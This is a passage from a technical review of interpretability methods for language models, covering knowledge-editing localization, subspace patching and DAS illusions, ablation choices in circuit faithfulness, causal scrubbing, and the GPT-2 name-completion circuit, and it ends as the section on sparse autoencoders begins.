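Wang and Veitch removed this disadvantage by training the best edit they could find for each set of heads, with an objective that favoured truthful answers over untruthful ones. Trained edits at the probe-chosen heads worked about as well as training at all heads. But trained edits at random heads often worked just as well, so the success at the probe-chosen heads was not strong evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well, none of which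 had high probe accuracy.

The probe-chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may differ from random heads. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model, but it is still a clear counterexample to inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit, since a trained edit may give a component a function it did not have before. To support a claim about where a model normally does something, an experimenter needs to show that equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere. ROME also optimizes the value it inserts, and it succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J that Hase and colleagues tried.

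### Edits that also remove the old answer

The rewrite score measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. In the simplified model above, layer 2 still adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" after the edit to layer 3, so the model might still give that answer to another prompt. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a different kind of localization prevents this.

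They argued that methods like causal tracing favour components that turn a fact into an answer, because these affect the output most directly. They looked instead for the MLPs that first add the fact to the representation of the subject. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they used patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLPs that feed those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the same number of trainable weights for each localization method.

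In one task, Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they associated with 16 or 64 athletes. Only edits to the fact-lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat edits based on other localization methods by more than 40% in giving the new answer. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the original answers after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs. Probes also found that early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

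The advantage varied by task. When the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf, most of the localization methods did about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to fact-lookup MLPs again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing with any method, so the retraining test could not distinguish between them.

These results count against a general conclusion that localization is useless for editing, but they don't support using causal tracing to choose where to edit. Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' doubts. Guo and colleagues also compared average results for sets of components and did not test whether the best layer differs from fact to fact.

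### How researchers choose layers now

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, give a likely reason why tracing individual facts helps so little. They tried every layer for every fact in three models and five datasets, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The shared layer was usually almost as good, with rewrite accuracy mostly above 95%. If one layer suits nearly every fact, even choosing the layer for each fact perfectly could improve results only slightly. The best layers differed between models but were similar across datasets, so an editor can find them by testing a small sample of facts.

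Tracing still gives some guidance about the best layer on average. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing worked better than random ones, but usually not as well as layers chosen by their own gradient-based method. The gradient-based method's advantage over tracing was often small, averaging 1.94% in the overall score on GPT-2 XL. It was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where rewrite accuracy with ROME was 0.69 at the traced layer and 0.75 at the layer chosen by the gradient-based method.

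*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers of Gemma3 on four of five measures. The last three layers are a weak baseline, since the last layer was the only layer where ROME did noticeably worse in GPT-J. The result doesn't show that tracing is better than picking an arbitrary middle layer.

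Locating a fact and then editing it remains a mainstream approach, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), but researchers choose the layer in different ways. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region without matching it exactly, so they chose layers by measuring how well edits worked. *Moir* (2026), which introduces another editing method, instead traces facts in six models and edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined indirect effect. In some of Datta and colleagues' tests, tracing took about as long as trying an edit at every layer, so it does not necessarily save time.

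## Patching a subspace that the model does not use

Causal tracing replaces whole activations, each of which can contain information about many things. Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation, usually its component along a single direction. If the output then changes as predicted, that does not prove that the model stores the variable being studied along that direction, because a patch can change the output by a route that the model does not normally use.

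### Replacing one direction

Let a and b be the activations at the same place in a model for prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length one. To patch from A into B along v, the experimenter gives b the same extent along v as a:

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b)v

The patch replaces b's component along v with a's and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if a = (3, 1), b = (0, 2) and v = (1, 0), the patched activation is (3, 2).

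Features rarely line up with single coordinates, so the researcher has to search for v. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a search method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, with an internal variable such as "the repeated name comes first". For any two prompts, the algorithm predicts the output on one prompt if that variable took its value from the other. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent then rotates the axes of the activation space until patching along one or more of the new axes produces the predicted outputs as often as possible.

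The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted output. DAS found perfect alignments in its first two tests, which were on small reasoning tasks. One of these alignments, for a variable representing whether one word entails another, turned out to break down into representations of the two words' identities.

### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

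Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and w. Coordinate u is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but no later weights read it, so it is *causally disconnected*. Coordinate w would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every prompt, so it is *dormant*. The model therefore can't be using either coordinate to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

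Now take v halfway between the two axes, v = (u + w)/√2, or (1/√2, 1/√2) in coordinates. Prompt A has the activation (1, 0) and prompt B has (−1, 0). Their extents along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

b′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1)

The patch has moved w from 0 to 1, although w was the same for both prompts. Patching along u alone, along w alone or across the whole activation leaves w at 0:

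| Patch from A into B | Resulting (u, w) | Change in w |
|---|---|---|
| Along u | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along w | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, 1) | 1 |

If v makes an angle α with the u axis, w changes by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°. A search for the strongest effect will therefore tend to choose a v that mixes the two directions equally.

The hidden layer of an MLP has many directions that could be part of such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and its output weights map their activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of this hidden space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, but activations along them can still vary with the prompt.

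### Name order and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Zhang and Nanda. The correct answer is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to predict the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

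They measured success by how far a patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% removes the average preference for the right name, and a larger one reverses it. They also counted how often the model switched to the wrong name. All figures are percentages:

| What they patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: switched | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: switched |
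|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The effect in the MLP mostly disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. This result is a little less clear-cut because the later components together read every direction in the residual stream. The researchers therefore counted a direction there as ignored if the three heads most responsible for choosing the name did not read it.

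They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that patching caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a successful patch isn't evidence that an MLP at this position has learned to represent their order.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the part of the direction that the model ignores, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 were very close to a similar intervention on a single direction. Without the ignored part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This suggests how ROME can succeed in layers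 that don't store the fact, which Hase and colleagues had observed.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which all information passed forward at a token must go through, and checking more than the model's final output. In an MLP, the basic checks are to remove the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, patch the whole layer, and compare how much each part of the direction varies between prompts.

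### Whether this is an illusion

Several developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. The prompts make activations vary in some directions, and later weights ignore others. The two sets need not be at right angles, so a faithful direction can easily include a part that later weights ignore.

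They illustrate this with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had introduced. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so the output is x. The third unit clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is always 0, but patching along the sum of the two gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and also outputs 5. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also contains a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues removed that part, patching raised the output only from 1 to 1.8. The patch kept 20% of its effect, so the direction failed the check even though both sides consider it genuine.

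The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), to the length of one that the patching formula assumes. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 again and there is no loss, although Wu and colleagues say the loss would be larger. However, the combination of the first two units also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output. The check therefore can't separate the two explanations in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that their distinction is artificial here, since rotating the axes gives the suspicious direction the role of the third unit.

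In real models, part of the disagreement is about what counts as a result. Wu and colleagues consider a patch that switches 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and contrast it with accuracies of around 85% in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer. At the average logit difference of about 3.5, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a considerable effect, but anyone who measured only accuracy would have dismissed this direction.

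The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way probably wouldn't work for other pairs. The experiment supports only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", which isn't a plausible explanation of factual recall.

The two sides agree that the layer 8 MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Wu and colleagues concluded this after repeating the experiment and obtaining 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

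Researchers still disagree about whether a direction is misleading just because its effect depends on a part of it that the model ignores. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP could instead contain two real representations that cancel out. In the example with u and w, patching along (u − w)/√2 moves w to −1, which exactly offsets the patch along v. They consider such a cancellation unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. The control with random weights supports their view and doesn't depend on the definition of an illusion.

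### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally only rotates the activation space, which assumes that the model represents variables along straight lines. Some networks seem to use curved representations, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

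The theorem assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that each input gives a different activation in every layer. It also requires every layer to have some activation that produces each possible output, and the network to be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It distinguishes the activations for any two inputs and makes the patch result in an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

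They then trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. One task was to decide whether the objects in two pairs either match in both pairs or differ in both. With rotations, a small trained network fitted the expected algorithm much worse in its third layer than in earlier ones, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the computation happens. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained copy of the network.

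The results were more extreme for name prediction in the Pythia language models, which had 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover untrained models, because it assumes that the network can do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's own performance more closely.

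A flexible enough tool can supply the structure it is supposed to detect, as control tasks also showed for probing. The usual precaution of testing on new examples helps only if they differ enough from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts, but they don't think every such map explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation also has to predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to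 compare pairs of arrows. A lookup table for the original pictures gives no prediction for arrows. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names are poor explanations, even though they were perfectly accurate on familiar ones.

Accepting this response means giving up the claim that high intervention accuracy is enough to show how a network works, at least when the map is unrestricted. The response doesn't specify how different the new cases need to be. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task, so they don't offer a general rule.

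### Linear maps that join unrelated features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used maps that rotate the activation space and then apply a further linear transformation to just two coordinates. They searched Pythia-1b for a variable that should not exist, in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. With such a variable, "The man next to the counter" would lead to "is", and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". In many layers, they found directions that had this effect on new test sentences. Plain rotations had a weaker effect.

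A model may well represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The map links the two, so a difference in gender causes a change in number. This resembles the mechanism that Makelov and colleagues described, but neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, since the model may use both for other purposes. Their check, which removes the part the model ignores, could therefore miss it. These experiments also used the residual stream, so working there is not a sufficient safeguard either.

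A second case tested a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B computes a variable for carrying the one when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If it does, patching in that variable's value from a sum with no carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Other components may have compensated for the deletion, but the result is strong evidence that the model does not need these dimensions to add.

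They also plotted how the output changed across the plane formed by the two dimensions. For the gender and carry variables, ordinary prompts differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps along a curve, so the ablation is evidence only against this location, not against the algorithm.

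## Circuits under different kinds of ablation

Deleting two dimensions and finding that the model could still add is an ablation experiment, and researchers test circuits in a similar way. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, which gives the circuit's faithfulness score. The score depends on what replaces the ablated activations, so the same circuit can look nearly complete with one replacement and poor with another.

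### Four replacement values

Besides setting a component's activation to zero, an experimenter can replace it with its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation) or its value on a different, randomly drawn input (resampling ablation). Optimal ablation, the newest of the four methods, replaces it with the constant that harms the model's performance least on average.

Suppose a component adds a number to a model's output, and on four equally common inputs that number is 4, 4, 5 and 11. If importance is the average size of the change in the output, the same component gets four different scores:

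| Ablation | Replacement | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Resampling | 4, 4, 5 or 11 at random | 2.75 |
| Mean | 6 | 2.5 |
| Optimal | 4 | 2 |

Zero ablation gives the highest score because it also removes the 4 or more that the component adds on every input. The other methods keep a typical contribution, so they measure only the effect of differences between inputs.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with their activations from other questions, hardly changed the preference. Their activations were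 nearly the same for every question, so the model depends on that constant signal, but there is no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular country. The comparison with random neurons could not distinguish between supplying a constant signal and carrying information about the country.

A check can show that a circuit recovers less of the model's behaviour than reported, or that fewer components are needed. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges (connections between components) and reportedly recovers 90% of the model's performance. If it recovers only 40% under another ablation method, the model may rely on something outside the circuit. If 50 of the edges recover 90% by themselves, the circuit contains edges that the task doesn't need.

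### Causal scrubbing of two small models

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, uses resampling to test detailed explanations. The researcher specifies what each component computes, and the algorithm replaces every activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a component only computes whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation for (5, 6, 7) can come from (8, 0, 4). Components that don't matter according to the explanation get activations from arbitrary inputs. The algorithm makes all these replacements in the same run, and the model's performance should stay the same if the explanation is correct.

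One test used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The first hypothesis was that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Testing this hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance, where 0% corresponds to randomly shuffled outputs. The figure rose to 93% when the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. It fell to 72% when they added claims about how the three heads get their information.

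The 72% result is less impressive given the altered model's loss, a measure of prediction error. The average loss in that test was 1.22, whereas giving every string the same probability of being balanced could have achieved 0.57. The model was often confident and wrong, which this measure penalizes heavily.

The standard account of induction heads did worse. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later breaks off at "Durs", a model can use the earlier occurrence to predict "ley". According to this account, one head records at each token the token before it. An induction head in the next layer then finds a token that followed "urs" and copies it.

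*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion study, tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs. Resampling the induction heads' outputs raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of that increase it avoided. The standard account scored only 35%. Tested separately, its claims scored 90% for what the heads copy, 79% for how they recognize the right position, and 51% for what they search for.

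The researchers then let more information reach the induction heads. Including the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens raised the figure to 62%. Letting the heads match the last three tokens raised it to 76%. It reached 91% when several first-layer heads ran without restrictions, but that version did not specify how those heads behave. A more specific version, which treated three of them as always attending to the current token, recovered 86%.

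This narrows the induction claim, since the heads copy tokens as expected but use more information to find them. Before seeing the result, some of the people who had proposed the mechanism guessed roughly how much the simple account would recover.

It is also unclear how to interpret a score of 35% or 72%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later regretted assuming that the percentages had a clear meaning, and did not know whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. The results contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later. A high score can be misleading too, because an incomplete hypothesis may pass if it ignores a correlation that the model depends on.

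### The name-completion circuit and its backups

The circuit that researchers have studied most is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the name-completion task from the patching experiments. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

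| Group | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
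| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers fail |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all other heads. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar, including that a name should come next, but not which name occurred twice. The full model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56. The circuit's average difference was within 0.46 of that, for a score of 87%.

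When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads unexpectedly started copying the name instead, an instance of the hydra effect. They added the eight backup heads with the largest effect to the circuit. The model may have learned these backups because it was trained with dropout, which favors networks that still work when some parts are missing, but nobody had tested this explanation.

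Backup heads also make the faithfulness score a poor measure of completeness. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference even though it left out the backup and negative heads. Wang and colleagues added a stricter test in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit included everything the model uses, both should have got worse by the same amount. They roughly did when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups. But the original paper also reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09.

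The circuit helped predict a new error. The circuit relies on detecting repetition, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, but the result is still evidence that repetition matters in the way they proposed.

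### How the score changes with the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then recalculated the score for the name-completion circuit with different methods.

Wang and colleagues specified connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues mean-ablated individual connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, which was arguably the closest test of the original hypothesis. The median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered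 the score, while computing the mean over more sentences raised it.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are both 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also produced the lower score on their data.

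The average also hides large differences between sentences. For a few sentences, the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, because a circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

To test whether a better method could find the correct circuit, researchers used a tiny transformer that another group had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge must be part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge isn't needed. Three automatic search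 methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model because their resampling-based results had been judged against a circuit defined by zero ablation. Against the resampling circuit, all three got a perfect score.

The right circuit therefore depends on what the researcher decides the task includes. For the name task, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation preserves its effect. Miller and colleagues' results don't refute the roles that the original study assigned to particular heads, but they show that the 87% figure depends on the testing method as well as the circuit.

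### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Independence requires the full model's performance to be statistically unrelated to the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges added at random.

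They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of the four are the greater-than circuit, which helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
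|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either circuit less faithful. Some of the removable edges in the name-completion circuit may belong to backup heads, which become important only when other heads fail. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues had counted a head as necessary if it mattered after they removed certain others.

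Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they capture something specific about the task. Failures on the strict tests are more informative than passes, because a circuit passes if the test detects no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. When the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with key words changed, knocking out the whole model did less damage on the two GPT-2 small tasks than knocking out only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

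### Smaller circuits with optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation can hurt performance by deleting information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but also by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. If an activation from a sentence about Gary replaces one from a sentence about Mary, later components may treat Gary as a candidate or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

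Their solution is to find the constant a* that minimizes the average loss of the ablated model:

a* = argmin over a of E[loss(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on input x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component's activation is fixed at a. Fixing the activation at a constant removes as much information about the input as zero, mean or resample ablation does. None of those methods can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant a*. On the name task, the loss from optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation.

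Small circuits appear much more faithful under optimal ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit for the name task had 88% lower loss with optimal ablation than with resampling, and 62% lower than with mean ablation. Li and Janson also introduced a better search method. When activations were replaced with ones from the same sentence with different names, the method found a circuit with 385 edges, less than half the size of the smallest equally faithful circuit from ACDC, an earlier automatic method.

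Circuits found by hand also performed closer to automatically found ones under optimal ablation. The best automatic circuits of the same size had 29% lower loss on the name task and 42% lower loss on the greater-than task. With the other ablation methods, automatic circuits smaller than the handmade ones had 70% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had made the handmade circuits look worse than they are.

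That conclusion assumes the handmade circuits can be trusted, which the tests are partly meant to check. The search also trains the constants together with the choice of edges. The constants can't encode which name is correct in a given sentence, but they may push the remaining components into an unusual state where they do the task better than normal. Trained edits at random attention heads similarly created an effect that was not there before. A low loss with optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that a circuit can do the task with a little help from the constants, but weaker evidence that the model normally does it this way.

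### Resampling as the default

Redwood Research argues for resampling, saying that it tests the claim researchers usually want to make. Researchers who call a component unimportant for a task usually mean that its activations carry no information about the current input that the task requires, not that the model would still work if those activations were zero. Resampling makes the activations independent of the current input while keeping them within the component's usual range. Zero ablation can take the network off-distribution, much as greying out pixels in an image can, and mean ablation may use a value that the component never produces.

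But a replacement can be normal for one component and still conflict with the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues give an example from Pythia-2.8B, a language model that had to state which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in another sport. A proposed circuit for the task also scored 0% under resampling. The circuit was meant only to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this score doesn't contradict the original claim, but someone who saw only the score might think the circuit contained nothing useful.

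Resampling also depends on which inputs the researcher draws from. If they all share a feature, such as the position of a name, the method can't show whether the model needs that feature. Drawing from more varied inputs removes more information but makes conflicting signals more likely.

Resampling is a sensible first check on a claim that a component carries information about particular inputs, and it would have revealed the problem with the capital-city neurons. But a low score under resampling is not enough to reject a circuit. If the score recovers with mean or optimal ablation, false information from the replacement activations may have caused much of the drop. Testing claims about signals that stay constant across the task requires zero ablation or a wider range of inputs.

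### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on an ablation method, they could still reach different explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with only two hidden layers of three units could contain many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could fit several incompatible interpretations.

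Yavuz found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. Patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference on their own. These counts come from the scores of possible next words, and Yavuz did not check the non-overlapping subsets by having the models write out answers.

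*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the circuit found for the name task in GPT-2 small depends on the researcher's choices. It ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, including the search objective, the ablation method and the measure of success. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

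Part of the low overlap comes from differences in size. Even when a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, the two share only 1% of their combined edges. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, pairs disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the search methods find some real structure, but not enough for two analysts to be confident of reaching the same conclusion. The combination of ablation method and replacement prompts explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. But fixing the ablation method reduced disagreement about a broader description, covering both layers and size, only from 73% to 70%, while fixing the measure of success reduced it to 59%.

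Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits with different components but interchangeable functions. Mahale tested for interchangeable functions and found that the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict. However, the two studies varied different things, and many of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, which may be too few to do the task at all. It is therefore contested whether the variation between circuits is mostly harmless.

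These checks narrow the original claim about GPT-2 small. The name movers and the heads that detect repetition still have support from several kinds of experiment, including tests in which they helped predict the model's errors. The evidence does not support treating the 26 heads as the complete or only circuit for the task.

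## Sparse autoencoders against random networks and simple baselines

A circuit is hard to describe when its neurons each respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then has to be a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

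Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find these directions. Many of the resulting features are easy to label, but SAEs trained on random networks also produce features that are easy to label. Such features are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that SAEs reveal what a model has learned.

### How an SAE splits up an activation

Let x be a model's activations at one token. The SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild x:

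z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and z lists the feature activations. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

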